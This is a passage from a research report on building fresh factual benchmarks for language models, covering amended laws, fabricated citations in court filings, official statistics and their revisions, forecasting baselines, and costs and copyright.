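A ruling can also stand while the law behind it changes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, some from as early as 1935. By September 2026, 51% of the decisions, and 67% of those by the Supreme Court, cited at least one provision that had since been amended or repealed. In a 2014 case, the Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not receive her dead sister's social security lump sum because the law did not list siblings as heirs. The current law does list them, so the right answer to whether a sister can receive the payment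 is "no" for the 2014 case but "yes" for the same claim today.

The researchers gave 13 open models the correct section of law, either as it stood on the day of the decision or as it reads now, and scored their legal answers out of 10. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points where the rule had changed, but did not lower it where only the wording had changed. The average drop is small, but an individual answer can go from right to wrong, so a question needs to give the date of the law it asks about. Of the 53 legal benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited, only 10 dated every item, and none scored models on whether they had used the right version.

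Question writers can look for overturned rulings in a citator, a service whose editors record how later decisions treat earlier ones. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) points out that citators make mistakes, but language models are not yet a safe replacement. The paper tested four models on classifying how later opinions had treated 239 earlier rulings. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79% of the time when sorting the treatments into five broad categories, but always choosing the most common category would have been right 65% of the time.

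Models did little better when given an opinion that stated the answer. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier decisions each opinion had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% fully right and GPT-5 got 71%, though GPT-5 got 82% on opinions from 1954 onward. Newer models may do better.

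### When the list of replaced documents has a gap

A tester could give the marking model a list of repealed laws and overturned rulings so it can reject answers based on them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what happens when such a list is incomplete. Its main experiment uses internet technical standards instead of legal documents because the standards' publisher keeps a reliable record of which standard replaced which.

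For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old standard for a date after it had been replaced. They also wrote correct answers, including one that cited the same standard for an earlier date, when it was still current. The marking models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. With a complete list of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the list, so that 24 old standards appeared as "in force".

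| Marking model | Outdated citations caught, no list | Caught, list with the replacement missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

All four models did worse with the faulty list than with no list, even though they were given both documents. When told that the list was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the cases it had missed with the faulty list. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

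The exact rates are uncertain because they come from only 24 citations, and it is an inference that the same effect occurs in law. Shah and colleagues also tried Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but that answer key failed their quality checks. Still, a citator that misses a reversal is much like a list with a missing entry. A tester who uses a citator should also give the marking model the rulings and describe the citator's entries as unverified.

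### Invented citations in court papers

Lawyers and people representing themselves sometimes file papers that cite cases an AI tool has made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about such material. It had 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it had 2,184 decisions, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill AI, 2026).

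The tripling may partly reflect judges and opponents checking more carefully. The database also misses fabrications that nobody noticed and those no court has ruled on yet. A Stanford CIS analysis of American lawyers' errors left out one lawyer whom judges had already questioned at a hearing, because there was no written opinion yet. The known cases are a very small share of all court filings, but a question writer cannot tell from a brief's appearance whether it is one of them.

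A corrected filing can still misstate the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026. A lawyer in that case had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. A program that checks only whether the cited cases exist would have approved the corrected version. Agreement among several filings may not make them reliable either. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings by the same lawyer (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

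The other side's lawyers normally have good reason to find such errors, as the state's lawyers did in Mississippi, but they may be using the same tools. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case over their use of AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

The question writer has to open the cited decision and read the relevant passage, because a quick search for the citation is not a reliable test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent invented authorities that appear in court papers. A search may therefore find an invented citation in a ruling where the judge condemns it.

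A filing can still support a question about its own contents, such as which cases a party cited, as long as the question doesn't imply that those cases are real. The writer should take statements of law from the statute or the original ruling. Saved copies matter as much here as they do for news. The Mississippi court took down its first restraining order and refused to restore it, and the text stayed in the public record only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

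### Correcting a client's account

Court judgments are useful for testing whether a model accepts a one-sided story. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) tests a model as a lawyer interviewing a client whose account is incomplete or mistaken. It uses 264 Chinese and 197 American cases. For each case, legal experts wrote pairs of facts, each giving the client's version and the version in the court record. The two versions conflicted in 69% of the 5,532 pairs.

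Another model plays the client and is given only the client's version. The "lawyer" has up to ten turns to ask questions before it writes a legal memo. Up to three models then mark the interview and the memo against both versions, and none marks the work of a model from its own company. Legal experts agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 422 marking decisions.

In one case, an injured factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan when leaving hospital and later believed it was illegal. The appeal court rejected that argument but cancelled the agreement as grossly unfair, because the worker had signed before anyone assessed the disability and for far less than the law provided. To do well, a model has to ask the client about the dates and payments, then argue that the agreement was grossly unfair instead of illegal.

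| Model | Facts covered | Facts handled correctly | Legal issues addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.425 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.348 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.730 | 0.482 | 0.348 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. The drop from the first column to the second shows that models often collected a fact but did not correct the client's version of it. In a dispute about a bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but it scored zero on the legal issues because it adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages. Models also did worse when clients deferred to them or volunteered little than when clients were cooperative.

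The answer key depends on which court the experts followed. In the factory case, the first court had treated the settlement as voluntary, so a key based on its judgment would have favoured the opposite conclusion. Some of the American facts are only allegations. When a defendant asks an American court to dismiss a case at the start, the court assumes that the complaint is true and decides whether it would justify a claim. One of the cases that Zhang and colleagues print in full ended at this stage, so its "undisputed" facts include some that no court had tested.

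### Is any legal benchmark refreshed from new filings?

As of early December 2026, no public legal benchmark appears to regularly replace its questions with new ones from court filings. The closest is a commercial test from the legal research company Midpage, which says it collects cases the day courts publish them and uses ones not yet in models' training data. Its tasks are long pieces of legal drafting, so they test much more than factuality. Vals AI ran a private test, CaseLaw v2, on decisions from after the models' training cutoffs, but has since archived it.

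Other projects have some of the necessary parts. *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests models on writing Chinese judgments, uses a fixed set of cases, though its makers say they could rerun their pipeline on new ones. The NitiBench+ leaderboard will add new models but keep the same 500 test questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) generates questions from German laws that changed after a model's training cutoff, which provides new legal facts without using filings.

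### Where to get the records

PACER, the online system of the American federal courts, provides dockets and most filings for a fee. It does not give the public sealed documents or cover state courts, which hear most American cases. CourtListener, a free site from the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers opinions from many courts and some PACER filings. In August 2025, Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener for the opinions behind 329 citations and retrieved 239, or 73%. Some of the others were missing from the site, but some had citations from a commercial database that CourtListener could not match, so it may hold more than 73% of these opinions.

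Chinese courts publish judgments on China Judgments Online, the source of DLawBench's Chinese cases. A judgment usually summarises each side's claims, but the complaint itself is a better source for what somebody alleged. *ChJGBench* warns that public judgments may not represent unpublished cases.

Published opinions are unrepresentative in the United States too. *Judge AI* (2026) notes that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. Dockets cover more of these cases but often do not explain why a case ended. After a private settlement, for example, the docket may show only that the plaintiff dismissed the case. A test could use that docket to check a model's answer about when the plaintiff dismissed the case, but not about whether the defendant paid to settle.

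### Private people in test questions

Suppose the port authority at Kelso Point sues Dana Whitlock, the invented diver, for missing a second crack, then drops the case a month later. The docket can answer the question "Whom did the port authority sue over the bridge inspection?" But every copy of the benchmark would then link her name to the accusation. If a copy ends up in a model's training data, the model may repeat the accusation to a future employer without mentioning that the case was dropped. In a closed-book test, the question also encourages models to guess, and a wrong guess links the accusation to somebody else. The question "On what date did the port authority drop its case?" tests a fact from the same docket without naming her.

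Removing names gives only partial protection. DLawBench's American records leave out the parties' names, but one keeps the exact dates of a family tragedy, the children's ages and the name of the local police department. Anyone could find the case from those details. It is a well-known Supreme Court decision, so the added harm is probably small, but similar details could expose a family whose case has had no publicity. The Chinese records replace names and streets with general labels, but the factory case still gives the date of the injury and the total payment to the hundredth of a yuan.

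This is harder in an open-web test, because a question with too little detail to identify a person may also have too little for a model to find the case. Disputes between companies, public bodies and officials acting in their official roles mostly avoid this problem. But a test limited to them would leave out most family cases and many criminal ones, so its score would not show how accurately models describe those areas of law.

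## Can new measurements and official statistics serve as an answer key?

Measurements and statistics mostly avoid the privacy problem of court records, because they usually describe a place or a whole population instead of a named person. They make a good answer key for questions about quantities if the question specifies which published version of a figure to use. Testers also need to check that a model could not have guessed the answer from earlier figures.

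| Data | Who records it | When it first becomes public | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather station | A national weather service | Usually within hours | What was the highest temperature at Denver airport on 3 December 2026? |
| Earthquake catalogue | An agency such as the US Geological Survey | Usually within minutes, as an automatic estimate | What magnitude did the agency first report for the earthquake? |
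| River gauge | A water agency | Usually within hours, as a provisional reading | How high was the river at Kelso Point at noon on 12 November 2026? |
| Official statistic | A statistics agency | On a date announced in advance | What unemployment rate did the agency report for November 2026? |
| Experiment or field survey | A research team | When the team first shares the result, often before the paper | By how much did the offer change the share of visitors who bought something? |

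For the first four kinds, a program can fill in a question template with a place, a date and a quantity, then look up the answer in a database. No model has to interpret an article, so the answer key can't contain a model's misreading. The figures come directly from the body that recorded them, often on government sites, which carry little machine-written text. Experiments take more work because someone has to write the question from the research plan and later find the matching result.

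### A new number can be easy to predict

On 4 December 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November. No model could have been trained on that figure before then, but a model that repeated October's rate of 4.1% would have been off by only 0.1 percentage points.

Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists the monthly unemployment rates from November 2025 to November 2026 as 4.5, 4.4, 4.3, 4.4, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. The table compares two ways of predicting the last 12 rates. One repeats the previous month's rate. The other subtracts 0.1 from it, to represent a model that expects unemployment to keep falling.

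| Prediction | Average error | Exactly right | Within 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last month's rate | 0.075 points | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Invented model: last month's rate minus 0.1 | 0.058 points | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Which one scores higher depends on the permitted margin of error. If only exact answers count, the invented model scores 58% and repetition scores 25%. With a margin of 0.1 points, the invented model scores 83% and repetition scores 100%. The invented model's lower average error doesn't show much skill either, because its rule happened to suit a year in which unemployment fell by half a point.

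A model tested from memory has to repeat an older figure, but that may be close enough. If the last rate in its training data was August's 4.1%, it could give that answer for September, October and November and be within 0.1 percentage points every time.

Testers should therefore publish the baseline's score beside the model's. One way to combine them is

1 − (model's average error / baseline's average error),

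which is zero for a model no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. The invented model gets 0.22. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) makes the same point about the S&P 500, an American share index. An error in index points tells a reader nothing about whether a model has learned something useful, unless the reader also knows the error from repeating the last closing value.

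Repeating the last value is not always the right baseline. Over the same 12 months, the monthly change in the number of US jobs varied widely, and repeating the previous month's change would have been wrong by an average of 151,000 jobs. Predicting no change in the number of jobs would have been wrong by an average of only 95,000. A model with an average error of 120,000 would do better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

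How a question expresses the quantity also matters. If it asks for total employment, which is about 159 million jobs, a 1% margin allows an error of 1.6 million, so anyone who repeated last month's total would pass.

Stronger baselines are available. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends ARIMA, a family of statistical models that project a series from its own past values, as a baseline that takes little compute and is still hard to beat. It notes that language models given only a prompt can be less accurate than such methods. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares models' estimates of 16 American economic indicators with an automatic ARIMA forecast and with economists' forecasts collected by Bloomberg. Its tests found no evidence that the models were copying the economists.

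### One month, four official answers

How many jobs did the American economy add in June 2025? The answer depends on the date of the release.

| Release date | Change in jobs in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | +147,000 |
| 1 August 2025 | +14,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 |
| 6 March 2026 | −20,000 |

The first three figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official table of revisions, and the fourth comes from nteract's *The jobs report has a second draft*. An answer key written in July 2025 would mark "employment fell" as wrong for June, although every estimate since September has shown a fall. Of the 23 months in 2024 and 2025 for which nteract lists a first estimate, four first showed a gain that had been revised to a loss by March 2026.

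The agency revises its figures because the first estimate comes out before all the employers in its survey have replied. The survey covers 121,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026). Each new release normally revises the figures for the previous two months. Since 2003, the average difference between the first and third estimates, in either direction, has been 51,000 jobs.

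Once a year, the agency also adjusts its figures to match tax records that cover nearly all employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that this lowered the number of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average adjustment of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The next adjustment, due in February 2027, looks much smaller. *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (Sheehan, 2026) reports a preliminary cut of 79,000 jobs.

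Question writers should name the release and its date. Nobody knows the exact answer to "How many jobs did the US add in June 2025?" First estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) have a 90% margin of error of plus or minus 136,000, according to The Journalist's Resource, and the latest figure for June is 167,000 below the first. "What change in jobs did the BLS report for June 2025 in its release of 3 July 2025, seasonally adjusted?" has one exact answer, 147,000, which later revisions won't change. The words "seasonally adjusted" are necessary because the same release also gave an unadjusted gain of 517,000.

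Question writers can apply this rule to old statistics too. The agency's archive has every value published since the first estimates for May 2003, and the San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* points to copies of each release at two other Federal Reserve banks.

If a question doesn't specify a date, its answer can become outdated within weeks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026) reported that on 4 December 2026 the agency cut its estimate of September's job gain from 60,000 to 3,000. A model that found the new figure would be marked wrong if the answer key still had the old one. Instrument readings can change too. Seismologists revise magnitudes as data arrive from more stations, and water agencies release provisional river levels that they check later.

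### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live forecasting test that generates many of its questions from data series. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe how it works:

1. Every night, a program collects new questions and the latest outcomes.
2. For questions from data, it fills in a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The series come from sources such as FRED, a collection of economic statistics, and Yahoo! Finance.
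3. It takes other questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event.
4. Every two weeks, it releases a set of questions, and teams have 24 hours to submit probabilities for their models. Each data question can require forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
5. When a date arrives, the program looks up the outcome and updates the scores.

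Automatic lookup of outcomes avoids many disputes about wording. Even on Metaculus, a carefully edited forecasting site, organisers cancel roughly 8% of questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. Questions about official data can also end up without an answer. During the 2025 government shutdown, the BLS did not collect household survey data for October, so that month has no official unemployment rate.

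ForecastBench scores its data questions against the latest available value rather than a single fixed release, so a revision can change the outcome after it has scored the forecasts. For example, the answer to a question about whether employment rose in June 2025 would have changed from "yes" to "no" that September. This may bring the scores closer to the truth, but it also means that the same forecast on the same question can receive different scores at different times.

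The simplest baseline is to answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. This baseline is too easy to beat on many data questions. If protests rose by 10% in a fifth of past months, a program that always answered 20% would average 0.16 as long as that pattern continued. A model that scores better than 0.25 may therefore know only how often something usually happens.

The benchmark also compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate forecasts. In 2024, the best models did about as well as the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On data questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above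 the superforecasters, though those rankings were preliminary.

The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know which data sources the questions come from and can train for them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound for any test that reuses question templates.

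The market questions need a different baseline, because the prompt can include the market's own estimate. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a program would score by repeating that estimate. On ForecastBench's scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, this program would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. But 442 of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested did significantly worse than the estimate they had been given, and none clearly beat it after he corrected for the number of tests.

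### Predicting experiments before publication

Experimental results can be harder to extrapolate than next month's unemployment rate. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* introduced BrainBench, the best-known early test of this kind, in 2024. Test-takers see two versions of a recent neuroscience paper's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and choose the one they think is real. Models chose correctly more often than neuroscientists.

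It is unclear how much understanding of neuroscience this requires. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that small models trained on scientific text with the order reversed matched or beat the experts on BrainBench. A model may be able to pick the real summary from statistical patterns that a human reader would not use. BrainBench's papers had also already been published, so their results were new only to models whose training data predated them.

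In other early work, researchers asked models to predict the results of social science experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of many effects, including some from unpublished studies, and often did so more reliably than human experts.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much newer models. Economists often register a public plan before they run an experiment. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from these plans without seeing the results, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, then predicted the effects from the plans without web access. Of 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers had a usable result that matched the question closely enough.

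GPT-6 Astra could be tested only on papers first released from May 2026 onward, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The next table shows mean squared errors on the same 862 questions.

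| Prediction | Stated training cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | none | 0.035 |
| Always zero | none | 0.040 |

Some of the results may have leaked before the papers appeared, because researchers often present findings first in talks or on their websites. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded the affected papers. The stated cutoff for GPT-6 Astra may also be too early, since *FinCutBench* puts the end of the model's knowledge in June 2026, after some of these papers came out. The older models are the best evidence that leaks explain little of the result. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, although Opus's training data ended at least eight months before any of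 the papers appeared.

The answer key is uncertain, because an experiment on a sample of people only estimates the true effect. Vivalt allowed for this by subtracting each result's squared standard error, a measure of its random variation, from the squared error of the prediction. On the 538 questions with the necessary figures, this lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, so more than a third of its apparent error was probably noise in the experiments.

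These accurate predictions make experiments less useful for testing abstention or search. If a model can estimate an effect closely from the plan, a correct answer does not show that it found the paper. Vivalt selected detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict from. A question writer who wants an unpredictable answer could choose results that several offline models got badly wrong.

### Quantities without explanations

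Measurements and statistics are best for questions about how much, how many, where and when. They can also supply questions about places that national news doesn't cover, if someone keeps records there. But a program can generate thousands of nearly identical questions from them, and a high score on questions about river levels, for example, is weak evidence that a model gets other facts right.

New measurements and official statistics rarely explain why something happened. The gauge at Kelso Point might show that the river was unusually high when the bridge closed, but not whether high water cracked the pier, who found the crack or why the engineers closed the bridge. The November jobs report shows a loss of 6,000 jobs but doesn't include employers' reasons. Experiments are a partial exception, because they can show that an offer changed how many people bought something, though usually not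 why any one customer did.

Some datasets also depend on journalism. ACLED, the source of ForecastBench's protest counts, compiles its records largely from news and other reports, so unreported protests may be missing from the count. To write questions about who organised a protest or what the organisers wanted, a question writer needs the reporting itself.

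## What would a rolling supply of questions cost?

A news story costs far more to produce than a river-gauge reading, but a test can often use stories a newsroom has already paid for. On that basis, 200 checked questions a month would cost about $12,500, and 1,370 would cost about $53,700, under the assumptions below. A language model can draft a question for well under a dollar. More than nine-tenths of each budget pays for people's time.

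### What the published costs leave out

*LiveNewsBench* puts the cost of its release of just over 1,100 questions at $700, or roughly 63 cents each. The paper does not break down that figure, which almost certainly excludes the reviewers' time. The main reviewer, one of the authors, rejected about 15% of the questions and so had to read about 235 to accept 200. At ten minutes each and $25 an hour, that work alone would have cost nearly $1,000.

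The costs reported for other automated benchmarks are also mostly model fees. Such fees account for all of the roughly $4 that Li and colleagues spent on a day's OKBench questions. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes a pipeline that refreshes about 6,000 image questions for roughly $30. People checked samples of 10% and found 96% of the answers correct. *FinInteract* (2026), a test built on company filings, reports a cost of 31 cents per accepted question, a figure that expressly excludes human checks. About half of the 31 cents went on passages the program tried and rejected.

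Unpaid work can hide much of the cost. Student checkers spent 455 hours on *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), a benchmark drawn from news stories. Because some were volunteers, the project paid about $2,500, an average of $5.50 an hour.

Pay for annotators and checkers varies widely. The student annotators in *MRMR* (2025) got about $7 an hour and took ten minutes to annotate a question and four to validate one. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that professional annotators of an earlier dataset got $25 an hour, and *SATA-BENCH* (2025) paid at least $35. Legal experts got about $30 an hour for *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues paid $40 to $60 to those who validated DLawBench's marking. For *CiteEval* (2025), a test of how well models cite sources, a contractor charged $31.50 per item for three independent checks.

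Questions that experts write from scratch cost far more. According to *EternalMath* (2026), Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, cost at least $566,296. The estimate assumes 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations and five 109-minute reviews of each task, paid at the occupation's average wage. The paper gives this figure a confidence rating of low to medium.

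| Benchmark | What the figure covers | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| OKBench | Model fees | $0.002 |
| MMBench-Live | Automated pipeline | $0.005 |
| FinInteract | Model fees | $0.31 |
| LiveNewsBench | Not broken down | $0.63 |
| CiteEval | Three human checks | $31.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes for question writers | $200 |
| GDPval | Estimated expert time | $429 |

### Two monthly budgets

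The smaller budget buys enough questions for a rough monthly score, and the larger one buys enough to detect a month-to-month change of about three points. Both budgets are based on ten models answering every question twice, once with web search and once from memory.

Two people check each draft, and a third settles any disagreement. The budgets assume that the two disagree on 8% of drafts, the same rate as LiveNewsBench's two reviewers. Both budgets allow 15 minutes per check, longer than the published times, because the checker also has to trace the fact to its first report and look for earlier ones. At the same 15% rejection rate, the two budgets have to cover 235 and 1,612 drafts.

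| Item | Assumption | 200 questions | 1,370 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 63 cents per draft | $150 | $1,020 |
| Checking | 2.08 checks per draft, at $35 an hour | $4,280 | $29,340 |
| News subscriptions | 20 or 60 outlets at $20 each | $400 | $1,200 |
| Court records | One draft in ten, 30 pages at 12 cents | $90 | $580 |
| Running the test | 10 cents per answer with search, 1 cent without | $220 | $1,510 |
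| Expert marking | One answer in 20, three minutes each, $50 an hour | $500 | $3,430 |
| Legal review | 4 or 12 hours at $400 | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| Upkeep | Recheck 5% of the last three months' questions, 15 minutes each, $35 an hour | $260 | $1,800 |
| Editor and engineer | Half a post or one full post, at $10,000 a month | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$12,500** | **$53,680** |
| **Per question** | | **$62.50** | **$39.18** |

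The pay rates for checking and marking are based on the published rates. The figures for subscriptions, model fees, lawyers, upkeep and staff are guesses, which anyone planning a test should replace with actual price quotes.

Checking time matters most in the larger budget. If a check took five minutes instead of 15, the total would fall by about $19,600. Checking only a random tenth of the drafts would save about $26,400, but roughly 15% of the published questions would be ones a reviewer would have rejected. The set may still be good enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but not to measure how often a model is right.

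Running the test is cheap only if the answers are short and the searches few. The estimate of 10 cents per answer covers three searches at a cent each and 7 cents in model fees. Most models used two to four searches per LiveNewsBench question. A research agent that cost $2 per answer would raise the bill for ten models to about $4,000 for 200 answers per model, or $27,400 for 1,370. Even with short searches, the Columbia team ran only six models on the full test set, to save money.

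A model marks the other 19 in every 20 answers at negligible cost. Having experts mark all of them would cost $10,000 for the smaller test or $68,500 for the larger one. If each answer were a full reply that took a journalist an hour to check, marking even the smaller test would cost $200,000 a month.

Besides money, a team is limited by how many questions its pipeline can draft. LiveNewsBench's pipeline produced about 170 questions a month from October to December 2025, before human review. A team that wanted 1,612 drafts would need more than nine times as many, so it would have to use more sources, write several questions per event, or both.

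The court-records line uses the price PACER will charge from January 2027. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, District of Nevada's *Temporary PACER Fee Update* (2026), the fee will rise from 10 to 12 cents a page for five years. Users whose fees total $40 or less in a quarter will pay nothing; the current limit is $30. The new limit covers 333 pages a quarter, too few for the smaller budget, which needs about 720 a month.

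Judges' opinions are free, and courts may exempt academic researchers and nonprofits from the fees, according to the Omaha Daily Record's *Judiciary Doubles Waiver For Access to Court Records*. The article also gives a maximum of $3 per document, the price of 30 pages at the old rate. Under an older fee schedule from the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy body, this cap didn't cover transcripts, and researchers had to show cause for an exemption. If the transcript rule still applies, a 300-page trial transcript will cost $36.

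### Licensing stories or getting them early

A team might pay publishers for permission to store their articles, give them to models in a supplied-document test and release them later with the answers. Prices for such licences are not public. The leaked prices are for deals that let AI companies use news in their products. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a deal between News Corp and Meta worth up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's deals with two Indian newspaper groups may be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

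Even $3 million a year comes to more than $1,000 per article at 235 articles a month. The price for a test should be far lower, because a test does not show the articles to millions of readers. One new collective licence already ties payment to use. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, notes that publishers might get less when an AI product uses their content only to check a fact.

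If licensing costs $25 per article and each draft uses one article, it would add about $5,900 to the smaller budget and $40,300 to the larger. Each $10 increase in the price per article would add $2,350 or $16,120, respectively.

A licence could also give the team embargoed stories before publication. The team could then write and check its questions in advance and test the models as soon as a story appears, before other sites copy it. During the embargo, it could run closed-book and supplied-document tests, but not an open-web test, because the model would have no page to find. The team would also have to draft the questions with an open model on its own computers, because using a commercial model would give the story to one of the companies under test.

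### Commissioning reporting for the test

Investigative journalism is far too expensive to commission for a test. Mother Jones' *Cost of the NYT Magazine NOLA Story Broken Down* (2009) itemises a two-year investigation into deaths at a New Orleans hospital after a flood:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two years of a staff writer's time | $200,000 |
| Editing | $70,000 |
| Lawyers | $40,000 |
| Photography | $40,000 |
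| Extra magazine pages | $24,000 |
| Fact-checking | $10,000 |
| Web production | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$394,000** |

These rough figures are in 2009 dollars and leave out rent, equipment and libel insurance. According to ProMarket, the economist James Hamilton put the cost of a Pulitzer-winning *Washington Post* series at a similar $400,000. If each story supplied 20 questions, a $394,000 story would cost $19,700 per question, and an ordinary cover story for the same magazine, which averaged about $40,000, would cost $2,000 per question.

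Routine local reporting is more realistic. If a reporter covers one council meeting, school board meeting or court hearing a day, files 20 stories a month, and each story supplies two draft questions, the smaller budget requires six reporters and the larger one 41. In the New Orleans breakdown, a staff writer cost $100,000 a year, and editing, fact-checking and lawyers added 60% to that. At those rates, each reporter costs about $13,300 a month.

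| Arrangement | 200 questions | Each | 1,370 questions | Each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting already published | $12,500 | $63 | $53,700 | $39 |
| Licensed or embargoed | $18,400 | $92 | $94,000 | $69 |
| Commissioned | $92,500 | $463 | $600,000 | $438 |

Commissioned questions would therefore cost about as much as GDPval's tasks. The team would get facts that nobody else had recorded, from places that national outlets ignore, and those places would get some news coverage.

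It would be cheaper to pay reporters already at the meeting to note one or two more checkable facts, such as who seconded a motion. At half an hour per fact and the same salary, each would cost about $26, so 235 would cost about $6,100 before editing. The facts would be useless for an open-web test unless the newspaper printed them.

### What copyright allows

US copyright law protects the wording of a news article but not the facts in it. Anyone may publish the question "By what vote did the council decide to close the pool?" with the answer "6 to 3", even if someone else reported the count first. But a test team needs permission or a legal defence if it saves the article, puts it in a model's prompt or releases it with the benchmark.

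The usual defence to a copyright claim is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A private copy kept to check an answer is probably the easiest to defend. Releasing 1,370 full articles a month would be much harder to defend, because people could read them instead of visiting the publishers' sites. A safer release would contain each question, its answer, a link to the article and, at most, the sentence that supports the answer.

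The main American cases concern training and chatbots rather than tests. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and as of early November 2026 the judge had not ruled on fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the US government supports OpenAI's position on training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which backs neither side, agrees that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. By that reasoning, pasting whole articles into prompts might be riskier for a test team than analysing them to write questions, though the team would not be showing the text to the public.

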